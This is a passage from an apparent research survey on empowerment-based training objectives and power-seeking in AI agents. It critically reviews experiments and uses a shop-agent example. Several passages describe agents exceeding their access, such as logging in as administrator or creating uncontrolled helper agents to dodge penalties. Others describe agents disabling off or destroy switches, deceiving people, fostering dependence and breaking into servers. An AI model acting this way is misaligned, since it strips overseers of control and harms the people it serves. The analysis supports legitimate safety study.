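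Correcting one price is a similarly narrow goal, so an empowerment bonus could easily pull the shop agent away from it. Leibfried and colleagues propose changing the balance between reward and empowerment during training. Kobayashi (2026), in *Flexible Empowerment at Reasoning with Extended Best-of-N Sampling*, objects that such changes take effect only after the agent has relearned its value estimates. Kobayashi also warns that a bonus can leave the agent with a different policy from the one the task calls for, unless the bonus is a form of potential-based shaping. Kobayashi therefore leaves the reward unchanged and has the agent sample several actions from its task policy, favouring those with higher empowerment. Kobayashi reports that this improves learning on simulated locomotion tasks. A developer could do the reverse with a language model agent by sampling several commands and favouring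 those with lower empowerment. This might prevent some logins, but the model would still be as inclined to log in as before.

The 2019 survey concluded that the existing work was too limited to show that empowerment helps agents learn. It also describes experiments with several agents in social dilemmas, games where each player gains by acting selfishly but all lose if everyone does. A bonus for influencing the other players could make learning more stable. An agent trained this way would learn to exert influence through others, a kind of power that EELMA largely misses.

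### Scaling up to a survival game

*Scaling Empowered Agents* (October 2026) provides the best evidence so far about what an empowerment bonus does when it is the only reward. Ji and colleagues trained agents in a fast version of the survival game Crafter, with 17 available actions and no reward from the game.

The method uses two policies. The first seeks states of high empowerment and acts for 100 steps. The second then follows a randomly drawn skill, represented by 16 numbers, for up to 900 steps. The second policy earns more reward when the classifier can identify its skill more easily, so different skills come to produce different results. The first policy's reward for reaching a state is the reward the second policy is expected to earn from there, averaged over eight random skills.

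Crafter has 22 achievements, such as collecting wood or making a pickaxe. After a billion training steps, the agents unlocked an average of seven or eight per episode across five training runs. The best earlier agents trained without the game's rewards had reached about 5.5 in the same number of steps. The first policy learned to gather wood and saplings, build a crafting table and make tools. Early in training, some agents also surrounded themselves with plants and crafting tables when enemies appeared at night. Ji and colleagues describe this as building a house and show examples from all five runs, but they selected these episodes, so it's hard to tell how common the behaviour was. A comparison agent rewarded only for staying alive learned to survive but not to do the more complex crafting.

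The comparison with 5.5 somewhat favours the new method, which also copies the game and tries out extra skills from the copies, adding 0.9 simulated steps for every step that counts towards the billion. The achievements come from both phases, so they don't show how many the empowerment-seeking policy unlocked by itself. Ji and colleagues got the highest count, more than nine achievements, from a variant without the term that makes the skill reward a valid estimate of empowerment. The number of achievements therefore seems to depend at least as much on how widely the skills explore as on how much empowerment the agent has.

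Ji and colleagues compared their method with two older ones that maximise empowerment, including Mohamed and Rezende's, but only on three tasks with simulated robots. They wrote their own versions of the older methods because neither had complete public code. In a task with an ant-like robot in an arena, the new method moved the robot to the centre, where it had the most room to move in any direction, while the older methods barely moved it. Nobody has shown whether an agent trained with an older method would also gather resources in Crafter.

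Even with these caveats, the agents did acquire tools and materials that no task required. This is unsurprising, because the reward measured only an agent's control over its own inventory. Survival and shelter are more interesting, because neither appears in the inventory. The agents presumably learned them because a dead agent can't collect or make anything.

The robot tasks show more clearly how much this choice matters. When Ji and colleagues calculated empowerment over all 42 measurements of the ant robot and its surroundings, the robot went to the centre of the arena. When they counted only the position of a ball in the same arena, the robot went to the ball. If a developer calculated the shop agent's empowerment over customer records, the agent would probably seek access to those records.

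A robot arm trained this way moved behind some blocks, where it could push them in any direction, and stayed there. The separate skill policy did the pushing. Ji and colleagues describe the first policy as accruing empowerment and the skill policy as spending it. A shop agent rewarded only for accruing empowerment would log in as administrator and then have no reason to correct the price.

Their experiments also provide evidence that training a policy with an imperfect estimator can raise estimated empowerment without improving behaviour. One version of the classifier learned to tell the ant's skills apart by tiny changes in its measurements, so estimated empowerment was high even though the robot hardly went anywhere. A more flexible classifier also gave higher estimates in this task but produced worse behaviour. In the ball task, the same classifier led to skills that moved the ball through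 only 280 of the arena's 576 squares, compared with 539 for the standard method. Ji and colleagues reduced the problem by adding noise to the measurements during classifier training, which hides the smallest differences, and by restricting the kinds of pattern the classifier could use.

A language model agent would have many more ways to exploit this, because it can produce endless trivial but distinguishable variations in text. If it leaves a note in a draft field, each possible wording is a different state. Adding noise to text is also harder than adding it to a joint angle, because a small change in wording can be trivial or can reverse the meaning, as when "refund" becomes "no refund".

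### Keeping a way back

The survival behaviour in these experiments looks worrying to anyone who wants to be able to switch an agent off, but robotics researchers see it as a possible safety feature. Rifel (2025), in *Empowerment-Guided Safety for Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, proposes penalising a robot when it moves into states with low empowerment, because it is unlikely to recover from them. For example, a robot that has fallen over can do much less than one that is standing. With this penalty, the designer wouldn't have to list every danger in advance. Rifel plans to test this on a balancing pendulum and then on a robot arm that must keep out of certain zones. The proposal gives expected results but no measurements. An earlier workshop paper, *Learning Efficient Representation for Intrinsic Motivation* (2019), also presents safe reinforcement learning as one of two uses for its empowerment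 estimates.

A penalty on the agent's own empowerment would instead make irreversible losses of control attractive. Suppose the shop agent can edit listings from its editor account, which gives it 2 bits of potential empowerment. If it finishes its task and then permanently locks the whole catalogue, it can no longer change anything and has 0 bits. If the penalty applies at every step, locking the catalogue avoids a penalty of $2\lambda$ for each remaining step. This wouldn't affect a task reward that checks only the one price, but the owner could no longer edit the shop.

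Penalising only empowerment above the do-nothing baseline would remove this incentive, because the agent would gain nothing by falling below the baseline. It wouldn't discourage the agent from locking the catalogue, though. The administrator account also complicates rewarding recoverability, since an agent with more access can undo more mistakes. The same 4 extra bits of empowerment could let it restore a deleted product or delete every product.

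### Attainable utility preservation

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) penalises an agent for becoming less able to pursue other goals, as well as for becoming more able. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli introduced it in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019). They were concerned that a developer who gives an agent the wrong reward may notice only after the agent has changed the world so much that correcting the reward no longer helps. Keeping the agent's ability to pursue other goals about the same leaves more room for correction.

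The developer chooses some auxiliary goals and works out how well the agent could pursue each of them after a given action. As Overman and Bayati (2026) set it out in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, the reward becomes

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}.$$

Here $Q_i(s,a)$ is the largest discounted reward the agent could earn on auxiliary goal $i$ if it took action $a$ now, and $\varnothing$ is the action of doing nothing. The denominator makes the penalty independent of the units of the auxiliary rewards.

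Suppose the shop agent has two auxiliary goals, each worth 0.5 if it does nothing. Editing the price field raises one of them to 0.55, for a penalty of $0.05\lambda$. Deleting the listing and creating a new one lowers the other to 0, for a penalty of $0.5\lambda$. If editing succeeds 90% of the time and recreating the listing succeeds 95% of the time, the agent prefers editing once $\lambda$ exceeds $0.05/0.45$, or about 0.11. Above $\lambda = 18$, the penalty for editing exceeds its expected reward, so the agent does nothing.

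AUP agents behaved conservatively in a range of gridworlds while still doing their tasks, even when the auxiliary goals were randomly generated and unrelated to what the designer wanted. The method also compared favourably with one that preserves the agent's ability to reach other states. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner's doctoral thesis, includes these results. One of the gridworlds has an off switch that the agent can disable. If the agent does nothing, it will be shut down and unable to pursue any auxiliary goal, so disabling the switch greatly increases what it could achieve. AUP penalises this increase, whereas a penalty on losses alone would not.

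*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied the method to SafeLife, a set of larger worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, where an agent can easily destroy patterns that its task doesn't involve. With a single random auxiliary goal, the agent completed its tasks and avoided many side effects with modest overhead. This is encouraging because the method didn't need a complete list of what people value. But the experiments measured damage to surroundings, which is only loosely related to power.

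In the shop, AUP would penalise the administrator login only slightly. The values $Q_i$ assume that the agent acts optimally afterwards. If it already has the password, doing nothing now only delays the login by one step, so any goal that needs administrator access is worth $\gamma$ times what it would be after an immediate login. The penalty is then at most $\lambda(1-\gamma)/\gamma$, which is about $0.01\lambda$ when $\gamma$ is 0.99 and $0.11\lambda$ when $\gamma$ is 0.9. At $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\lambda = 1$, a login that adds 5 points to success is still worthwhile.

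The baseline causes another problem once the agent has logged in. Doing nothing leaves it logged in, so AUP doesn't penalise it for keeping access to the account. But AUP does penalise logging out if the agent couldn't easily get back in. The developer could instead compare the agent's situation with one in which it had done nothing since the start of the run, which would penalise it for as long as it stayed logged in. But this gives the agent a reason to undo its own work. If the owner asks it to save an order that would otherwise be cancelled, it could collect the task reward and then cancel the order to bring the world back to the baseline.

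Random auxiliary goals are also less promising for a website than for a small grid. If a random goal depends on the text of the pages, it will mostly concern wording and layout, and a developer might need a great many goals before one involved customers' money. A developer who chooses the goals by hand again risks leaving something out. Each extra goal also adds a lot of computation, because the method requires an estimate of how well the agent could pursue it. For a language model agent, this might mean training or running another agent from the same page. Overman and Bayati list the need for these estimates among AUP's limitations.

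Stuart Armstrong objected to AUP in 2020 that an agent can also avoid the penalty by gaining power through helpers, because AUP measures only what the agent itself could achieve. Suppose the shop agent sets up a second agent with administrator access, tells it to keep sales high by any means, and gives up any way to control it. The shop now has a powerful agent in it, but the penalty may be small because the first agent can pursue its auxiliary goals almost as well as before, particularly if the second agent takes care not to change that. A penalty on the first agent's empowerment could be avoided in much the same way, because empowerment counts only what still depends on that agent's own later actions.

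Overman and Bayati also point out that AUP offers no principled way to choose $\lambda$ and no guarantee about how often the agent will still do something harmful. For a closely related rule, they prove that a large enough $\lambda$ makes the agent choose the baseline action every time. They use this result to ensure that at least one setting is as safe as the baseline. But this is reassuring only if the baseline action, doing nothing, is safe. A shop agent that stops halfway through changing prices could leave the catalogue in a worse state than if it had finished or never started.

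### Training teams to limit power

Li and Dennis provide the clearest numbers on penalising power during training, though their penalty is on the power teammates have over the learning agent. They define this power as how much worse off a teammate could make the agent by acting against it for one step and then returning to normal behaviour.

They compare two training methods. The first, PRIM, is the per-step penalty described earlier. The second, SBPR, replaces the penalty with a saboteur, who chooses the teammate's action with probability $\lambda$ at each step. In their simplest game, sabotage lowers the expected value of the risky action from 3 to $3 - 3\lambda$, exactly as the penalty does. They extend this correspondence to longer games and use it to prove that agents with such a penalty always have a stable combination of policies, in which no agent would gain by changing its own policy.

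A developer could therefore train an agent to limit others' power over it without putting a power estimate into the reward, as long as something can act as the saboteur. In the Overcooked kitchen, avoiding the shared pot lowers output from nine soups to eight. SBPR lost about as much task reward as PRIM at $\lambda = 0.25$. SBPR reduced the power over the two cooks to 118 and 71, compared with 86 and 77 for PRIM. The power over the first cook varied much more between training runs with SBPR than with PRIM, while the power over the second varied slightly less.

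The two methods differ much more when mistakes are rare and disastrous. In another version of the kitchen, the ingredients are chemicals, and mixing the wrong ones causes an explosion that costs 100,000. Li and Dennis set $\lambda$ to 0.0001 to match:

| Training | Task reward | Power over agent 0 | Power over agent 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 104.7 | 139,950 | 242,364 |
| PRIM (penalty) | 94.2 | 138 | 132 |
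| SBPR (learned saboteur) | 105.0 | 297,351 | 78,370 |
| SBPR (saboteur that always interferes) | 65.5 | 174 | 218 |

PRIM cut the power over both agents by a factor of about a thousand or more, and again lost a tenth of the reward. SBPR with a learned saboteur left total power about as high as it was with no protection. An episode lasts 105 steps, so at this $\lambda$ sabotage happens in only about 1% of episodes, and the agents rarely learn from it. Li and Dennis also tried a saboteur that interfered at every opportunity from the start of training. Power fell, but so did the task reward, because the agents met disasters before they had learned to cook.

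In a further test, removing a shortcut for estimating future reward slowed training so much that the agents never cooked anything, and their measured power was exactly 0. This is the simplest case of a low power score caused by incompetence.

The measure could be reversed for the shop, to measure how much the agent could reduce the owner's reward. An agent using the editor account might spoil one listing, while one using the administrator account could empty the catalogue, so the penalty would discourage logging in as administrator. It would also ignore a thousand harmless ways of wording a note, which a penalty on empowerment counts as power. But the measure covers only one step of misbehaviour. If deleting the catalogue takes a click and then a confirmation, an agent that behaves normally after the first click does no damage, so its measured power over the catalogue is almost zero. Li and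 Dennis leave longer deviations to future work.

This measure also has problems when there are more than two agents, because Li and Dennis average the power of all the teammates. If one teammate could ruin everything, adding nine harmless ones makes the average ten times smaller without making anyone safer. The average also misses what several teammates could do together if none could do it alone. Taking the highest individual value would fix the dilution but would still miss what teammates could do together, and Li and Dennis say that the best way to combine the values is an open question.

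### Power in text adventures

The experiments above measure power with a formula, which needs either a simulator or a learned estimate of what the agent could do. *Do the Rewards Justify the Means?* (Pan, Chan, Zou et al., 2023) uses labels instead. It introduces MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of 134 text adventures with more than half a million scenes. In each scene the agent picks one of the listed actions, and it earns points for achievements in the story. GPT-4 labelled the scenes for deception and other harms, and for economic, physical and social power. These labels make it possible to compare how much power and harm each agent's choices involved.

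A reinforcement learning agent trained on the points alone scored better than a player who chose at random, but there was some tension between scoring well and behaving ethically. Adding an artificial conscience made the agent behave better but score somewhat lower. The conscience was a language model that flagged harmful choices, and each flag lowered the agent's estimate of that choice's value.

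This conscience has an advantage over a penalty in bits because it responds to what an action means. Bribing an official and buying a lamp may each open one new path through a story, and so have similar empowerment, but a language model can easily tell them apart. However, the classifier has to recognise the harm from the text. In the shop, it might fail to flag the administrator login if the agent describes it as routine maintenance. The labels also only partly capture power-seeking, because they record whether a choice brings power or harm, not whether the player needed that power to reach the goal.

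The points are another reason for caution, because the games' writers chose which achievements earn them, and a story about ambition may well reward ambition. An agent that seeks power in such a game could just be learning what the writer rewards, as Crafter agents learned to collect items when the reward measured control over their inventory. Its behaviour is therefore weaker evidence about tasks like correcting a price, where extra power usually earns nothing directly.

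Overman and Bayati have since applied a penalty modelled on AUP when an agent chooses actions in MACHIAVELLI, without training the agent further. They report that it committed far fewer ethical violations and kept most of its game reward.

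## Experiments that reward human empowerment

The training methods described so far change how much power an agent gains or how much power it lets its teammates have over it. A developer could instead train the agent to increase what people can do, and leave the agent's own power out of the reward.

The main argument for rewarding human empowerment is that options help with almost any goal. If that's right, an agent can help people just by leaving them with more options, without a detailed model of their values, which are hard to infer from behaviour and change over time. Supporters add that no new technology is needed, since an estimator that can measure the agent's empowerment should also be able to measure a person's, given the person's actions as input. Any technical problem that stops developers from rewarding human empowerment should therefore also stop them from rewarding the agent's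 own.

The claim about technology seems too optimistic. A developer can log everything an agent does and run the agent thousands of times from a copy of the same page. Nobody can do that with a shop owner, who may act only a few times a day and makes most decisions away from the computer.

A more basic objection is that someone can have very high empowerment and still be unable to steer the future. Suppose a machine encrypts whatever a person types and uses the result to decide what happens to the world. Their typing determines the future, but, as with the scrambled buttons, they can't tell which key leads to which outcome.

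People also don't always want more power. An owner might require a colleague's approval for large price cuts because a typo could be expensive. That rule lowers the owner's empowerment, so an agent that maximised empowerment would have a reason to remove the rule, and to talk the owner out of hobbies that don't increase their future options. Supporters reply that most human drives, such as curiosity and the wish for status, are ways of gaining options. Even if that's true, the objective gives no weight to the other drives.

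An agent rewarded only for people's power still has a reason to gain power itself, because more access lets it help more. Supporters of this reward accept that, and they expect helpful and selfish agents to behave alike at first and diverge later. If they are right, seeing an agent log in as administrator wouldn't reveal which kind it is.

### Assistance without a known goal

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, turned the idea into a reward for reinforcement learning:

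$$R(s_a, s_h) = R_{\text{original}}(s_a, s_h) + c_{\text{emp}}\,\mathcal{E}_{\text{human}}(s_h).$$

Here $s_a$ and $s_h$ are the states of the assistant and the person. $R_{\text{original}}$ covers general requirements such as avoiding collisions, and $c_{\text{emp}}$ corresponds to $\lambda$. The paper's example is a robot that controls four doors. If the robot tries to guess where the person wants to go, it may open the wrong one, but if it maximises the person's empowerment, it opens doors B and C. It leaves A shut because the person can't fit through it, and D shut because it leads to the same place as C.

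They tested this in a small grid where heavy blocks trap a simulated person who is trying to reach a goal. The assistant can move the blocks but can't see the goal. They compared the empowerment assistant with one that guessed the goal from the person's moves, over 100 trials with the person trapped in the centre:

| Assistant | Person reaches the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
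| Guesses between two goals, one correct | 100% | 2.57 |
| Guesses between two goals, neither correct | 55% | 3.3 |
| Guesses among all squares | 50% | 2.27 |
| Maximises the person's empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

The guessing assistant failed when it put a block on top of the true goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no new information, and they stayed stuck until time ran out. The empowerment assistant avoided this, but the person needed nearly twice as many steps as when the assistant guessed the goal correctly. The extra steps matter for language model agents because they usually receive an instruction. A shop agent told to "change this price to £12" already has its goal, and would waste time by opening up other options first.

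In the grid, Du and colleagues could estimate empowerment by sampling 1,000 trajectories and taking the logarithm of the number of distinct final states. That was too slow for Lunar Lander, a game in which people steer a spacecraft onto a landing site, so they replaced empowerment with the variance of the final states after random actions. With this reward, the assistant learned to stabilise the craft, and people landed it more often, though an assistant that knew the landing site did better.

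Variance is a rough substitute for empowerment. A person who can reach only positions 0 and 10 on a line has 1 bit of empowerment and a variance of 25, while a person who can reach positions 4, 5, 6 and 7 has 2 bits but a variance of only 1.25. Random gusts of wind would also raise the variance without giving the person any more control, so Du and colleagues assume that noise is small and about the same everywhere.

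An assistant's planning horizon can matter as much as the measure of empowerment it is rewarded for. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2022) rewarded an assistant for the number of states another agent could reach. With a long planning horizon, the assistant opened a door and got out of the way. With a short one, it blocked the other agent from entering a narrow tunnel that led to a large reward but where few states were within reach.

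*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) rewards effective empowerment instead, so the assistant gets credit only for influence that the person's usual behaviour produces. The assistant maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, I(a^H_t; s_+ \mid s_t)\Big],$$

where $a^H_t$ is the person's action and $s_+$ is a state a random number of steps later. Because the sum covers the whole run, the assistant has a reason to act now so that the person has more influence later. A contrastive estimator like the one in EELMA supplies the reward. In the project's gridworld tests, this assistant remained effective as the researchers added obstacles, while the other methods struggled. In Overcooked, it outperformed earlier methods that also didn't know the person's reward. The people in both tests were simulated.

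The objective depends on what a person usually does, so it can fail to reward helping someone with regular habits. If a shop owner opens the shop's website only to click "export accounts", the click is perfectly predictable and the owner's effective empowerment there is zero. It is still zero if the export button breaks, so the assistant gets no reward for repairing it. The theorem that connects effective empowerment to average reward doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that people have many different goals.

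### A coding assistant that stops at the right place

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applied the idea to language models that suggest how to continue a half-written program, as GitHub Copilot does. The programmer accepts or rejects each suggestion, then keeps typing. The paper's method, called Empower, is meant to make the assistant write the obvious parts and stop wherever the programmer has a real choice to make.

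To find the stopping point, they take a finished program, cut it at a random place and ask a language model how probable the actual continuation is. They keep the longest stretch that satisfies

$$-\log_2 \hat{\pi}(\ell_{n+1:n+i} \mid \ell_{1:n}) < \eta.$$

Here $\ell_{1:n}$ is the text before the cut, $\ell_{n+1:n+i}$ is the next $i$ tokens (short pieces of text), $\hat{\pi}$ is the language model's probability and $\eta$ is a threshold. They then train the assistant to produce that stretch and stop.

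If the next five tokens have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.30, the first four have a joint probability of 0.83, and all five have a joint probability of 0.25. A threshold of $\eta = 0.32$ requires a joint probability above 0.80, so the assistant stops after the fourth token. With $\eta = 4$, the joint probability only has to stay above 1/16, so the assistant would also write the fifth token and continue.

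The connection to empowerment is the entropy limit described earlier, applied to the programmer instead of the agent. The information that the programmer's next token carries about the later text $\ell_+$ can't exceed the token's entropy:

$$I(\ell_{n+1}; \ell_+ \mid \ell_{1:n}) \le H(\ell_{n+1} \mid \ell_{1:n}).$$

The researchers don't know the programmer's true probabilities, so they can't compute the entropy on the right exactly. They estimate it from a single sample, as $-\log_2 \hat{\pi}$ of the token that came next. A predictable token has a low upper bound, so typing it gives the programmer little empowerment, and the assistant may as well type it.

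The bound doesn't show that unpredictable text is important. If the later program includes the token, as it normally does, the token's empowerment equals its unpredictability. An arbitrary name for a temporary variable then has as much empowerment as an equally unpredictable choice of algorithm, so Empower would stop and hand over to the programmer at both points.

The training set had 4,138 problems from the programming competition site Codeforces. Each came with one attempted solution by Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight language model, and the researchers kept the solutions that failed the tests. A model therefore wrote the "human" text in these experiments, although the ICML 2026 abstract describes the method as needing only human-written text. The researchers estimated the probabilities with the assistant model before training, without showing it the problem statement.

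They first tested the assistants with Gemma-3-27B playing the programmer on 554 problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of competition problems. It could type at most 10 tokens per turn, for up to 50 turns. When the assistant was Llama-3.1-8B, Empower more than doubled the share of problems solved compared with the strongest baseline. The researchers also scored each correct program as

$$0.999^{\,0.1 \times \text{tokens read} + 0.5 \times \text{tokens written}},$$

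so that an assistant gets less credit if the programmer has to do more of the work. A correct program for which the programmer reads 400 suggested tokens and writes 200 scores about 0.87. Empower beat all the baselines on this measure too.

The same model played the programmer and wrote the training solutions, which probably made the programmer's code easier to predict. This can't explain Empower's whole advantage, because some of the baselines trained on the same solutions with fixed or random suggestion lengths, and Empower also solved more problems than the baselines when a different model, Llama-3.3-70B, played the programmer.

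### The study with real programmers

Eighteen people then tried two assistants on a Python problem, without knowing which was which. They worked alone for 25 minutes and with each assistant for 15. One assistant was Llama-3.1-8B trained with Empower at $\eta = 4$, a much looser threshold than the 0.32 used in the simulated tests. The other was the same model without this training and with suggestions limited to 20 tokens. The researchers chose both assistants after a pilot study.

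| | Empower | Untrained, 20-token limit |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Participants who found its suggestions more relevant | 61% | 39% |
| Suggestions per participant | About 208 | About 333 |
| Acceptance rate | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Average suggestion length | 43.6 characters | 82.2 characters |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The preference was statistically significant ($p = 0.015$), but the difference in relevance was not ($p = 0.240$). These values match one-sided tests on counts of 14 and 11 out of 18 participants. Two-sided tests would give about 0.03 and 0.48, so the preference would remain significant, but by a smaller margin. The test for the difference in acceptance rates ($p = 0.0002$) seems to treat nearly 10,000 suggestions as independent, even though they came from only 18 people.

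Participants accepted a larger share of Empower's suggestions but fewer suggestions overall, about 17 per person compared with 21 for the other assistant. They may have liked Empower just because it interrupted them less and wrote less. The study can't separate that effect from the effect of how Empower chooses where to stop, because the other assistant was untrained and its suggestions were almost twice as long. Comparing Empower with one of the baselines trained on random lengths would have been more informative.

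The abstract of the ICML 2026 version keeps the 78% preference, its $p$-value and the 31% relative increase in acceptance. It omits the 2025 abstract's figures for a 38% reduction in suggestions and an average increase of 192% in the simulated programmer's success rate over a fine-tuned baseline.

Empower is supervised fine-tuning on selected text. The assistant never receives an empowerment reward, so the results don't show the effect of reinforcement learning with one. The researchers also didn't measure power-seeking, and their assistant had little opportunity for it because it could only suggest code, which a programmer might reject. The study is good evidence that an idea from the theory of empowerment can produce an assistant people like, but it provides very little evidence about agents that can log in to other systems.

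In their ethics statement, the researchers warn that someone could train an assistant to empower itself, which "would create a general power-seeking agent". They think their own method doesn't pose this risk because it focuses on collaboration with people. The warning is plausible, but they offer no experiment to support it.

They also suggest extending the method to agents that automatically take an action when the person would predictably have taken it. In the shop, this could lead to the behaviour that an empowerment penalty is meant to prevent. If the owner always logs in as administrator before doing anything else, that login is the owner's most predictable action, so an agent trained this way would log in as administrator even for a job that only needs the editor account.

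### What happens to bystanders

An assistant can also increase one person's empowerment by reducing someone else's. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) studies this in a five-by-five grid with an assistant, a user and a bystander. The user and the bystander each walk to a goal square, which moves once they reach it, and boxes can block their way. The researchers used PPO to train one assistant to increase the user's effective empowerment over the next three steps, and compared it with another trained to infer the user's goal and help the user reach it.

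They say that an assistant disempowers the bystander if

$$D_B = J_B(\pi_{\text{ref}}) - J_B(\pi_A)$$

is positive. $J_B$ is the bystander's effective empowerment added up over a run, $\pi_A$ is the trained assistant and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is an assistant that acts at random. They generated 100 random layouts for each of four sets of abilities. The share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment was:

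| What the assistant can do | Trained on the user's empowerment | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In one layout, the assistant moved onto the bystander's goal and stayed there. In another, the bystander started trapped in a corner. The user had no reason to go there, so the assistant never moved the box. The goal-inferring assistant often froze the bystander when the user was nearby, perhaps because it treated the bystander's movements as noise. The empowerment assistant had less reason to do this because its estimate of the user's empowerment already assumed that the bystander moves at random.

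The contrast between 27% and 96% is the strongest result, because only the training objective differed. The individual rates are harder to interpret. The definition counts any decrease, however small, so if the researchers applied it as written, random variation could put a harmless assistant near 50%. The rates are also measured against an assistant that moves boxes at random, which will sometimes free a trapped bystander by accident, so leaving the box alone counts as disempowerment. It would count as no change if the reference were an assistant that does nothing.

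Yang and colleagues also prove when such losses must outweigh any gains. Suppose some actions help the user but reduce the bystander's empowerment by at least $\delta_B$ bits each, and let $\eta$ be how much more often the trained assistant takes them than the random one. If all other effects give the bystander at most $\epsilon$ bits, the bystander loses overall whenever $\eta\delta_B > \epsilon$. For example, five extra actions that each remove 0.4 bits outweigh gains of less than 2 bits. The result mostly just adds up gains and losses, but it explains why the same layout can be safe with one assistant and harmful with another.

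To reduce the problem, they rewarded the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tested this on 110 layouts. The original empowerment assistant had disempowered the bystander in 106 of them, a much higher share than in the main experiment, so the two sets of layouts may not be comparable. The joint reward increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. The user reached significantly fewer goals.

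The shop also has bystanders. A stock manager might share the catalogue with the owner, and an agent that works only for the owner could lock listings to stop the manager's edits from getting in the way. To include the manager in the reward, the developer would need to know what the manager can do and decide how much weight to give the manager's empowerment. This would be even harder for customers and suppliers.

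### Objectives for many people

A plain sum allows an agent to take everything from one person if others gain enough. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes an objective that makes this harder, and *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) derives a revised version largely from axioms. Both papers start from the measure of goal attainment described earlier, $I_h = \log_2\sum_g C_h(g)^\zeta$, for each person $h$. In the 2026 version, the probabilities $C_h(g)$ are discounted for delay and depend on what the agent does and how people actually behave, including their mistakes.

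The agent combines these figures across people as

$$P = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h},$$

where a larger $\xi$ gives more protection to the people with the least power. With $\xi = 1$ and two people who have 1 bit each, the sum is $1/2 + 1/2 = 1$. If one of them drops to 0 bits, that person alone contributes 1, so no gain for the other can make up for it. With three people, however, the protection fails. The sum starts at 1.5, and falls to 1.25 if one person drops to 0 bits while the other two rise to 3 bits each. The agent would therefore take away one person's last choice to benefit the other two. To rule this out for any gains by 1,000 others, $\xi$ would have to be about 10.

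The objective then combines power over time and across uncertain futures:

$$L(s_t) = -\log_2 \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_{u\ge t}\gamma^{u-t}\,2^{-\eta P(s_u)}\Big)^{\rho}\Big].$$

Here $\eta$ discourages the agent from accepting a period of very low power in exchange for a period of high power, and $\rho$ discourages it from taking risks with people's power.

The agent maximises this only softly. It chooses each action with probability proportional to $2^{\beta Q}$, where $Q$ is the long-term human power it expects after that action, in bits. At $\beta = 5$, an action better by 1 bit is 32 times as likely to be chosen as the alternative. Heitzig and Potham recommend soft maximisation because their measure will almost certainly miss some important kinds of power, and an agent that maximised it fully might sacrifice them. But soft maximisation also leads to avoidable mistakes. If the agent repeatedly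 faces a choice between those two actions, it will take the worse one about 3% of the time, and after 23 such choices it will probably have done so at least once.

Several of the predicted behaviours are improvements on maximising channel capacity. An agent that maximised a person's channel capacity would offer them as many options as it could. This agent allows for people making mistakes when they have too much to choose from. If a person's decisiveness is $\beta_h$, it offers about

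$$k \approx \frac{e^{\beta_h}-1}{\zeta-1}$$

options. With $\beta_h = 2$ and $\zeta = 2$, that's about six. With six options, the person gets the one they want about 60% of the time and has 1.1 bits of power. With fifty, they get it 13% of the time and their power falls below zero, although the channel capacity would be 5.6 bits.

The agent would also ask people to confirm an order before acting on it. If people give the wrong order 10% of the time and lose 1% of the value with each step of delay, asking for one confirmation raises the discounted chance of getting what they want from 0.89 to 0.96. Asking for a second lowers it slightly. The agent would make binding commitments about how it will respond, such as labelling its buttons, because people can plan better when they know what it will do.

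In the 2026 analysis, the agent doesn't always let people switch it off. It usually leaves a pause button working, unless it expects people to press the button too often or to lose too much power while it's paused. For most settings, it disables a button that would destroy it, because people would then lose its help permanently. It might also give people false beliefs about each other if that helped them coordinate. Heitzig and Potham aren't sure that such behaviour is undesirable, since it occurs only when it increases human power by their measure, but anyone who doubts that measure has good reason to want the destroy button to work.

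The only experiment comes from the 2025 paper. A simulated person in a small gridworld is stuck behind a locked door, and the robot doesn't know where they want to go. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. This shows that the objective can produce help in one very simple case. To help the person, the robot first had to gain control of the key and the door. A strong enough penalty on the robot's own empowerment could have discouraged that.

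Heitzig and Potham expect some agents to gain more power than the people they help. For example, an agent might do research and share all its findings, while people understand only some of them. In a footnote to the 2026 paper, they call it debatable whether a power-seeking robot is a problem if people's power grows along with its own.

One possible problem is that people's measured power can depend on the agent's continued cooperation. Suppose one arrangement lets the owner reach 64 outcomes with the agent's help but only 2 if the agent stops helping, while another lets the owner reach 32 outcomes without the agent. With $\xi$, $\eta$ and $\rho$ all set to 1, and counting only a single moment, the agent prefers the arrangement that makes the owner depend on it unless it estimates its chance of failure at more than 1 in 31, or about 3%. An agent that overestimates its own reliability would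 therefore make people too dependent on it.

As a partial remedy, Heitzig and Potham suggest making the agent plan as if it had a small probability of turning into one that acts at random or tries to minimise human power. This would give it a reason to leave people with some power that doesn't depend on the agent. In the shop example, the assumed probability would have to exceed 3% before the agent gave the owner the independent arrangement, and a developer would have to set that probability without knowing how likely the agent is to fail.

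## How often language model agents seek power in tests and incidents

The benefit an empowerment penalty could bring depends on how often language model agents seek power without one. In recent tests on ordinary computer work, agents sought power in about 5% of tasks or fewer, but the rate rose sharply when they had no permitted way to finish. Then in July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

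### Agents as system administrators

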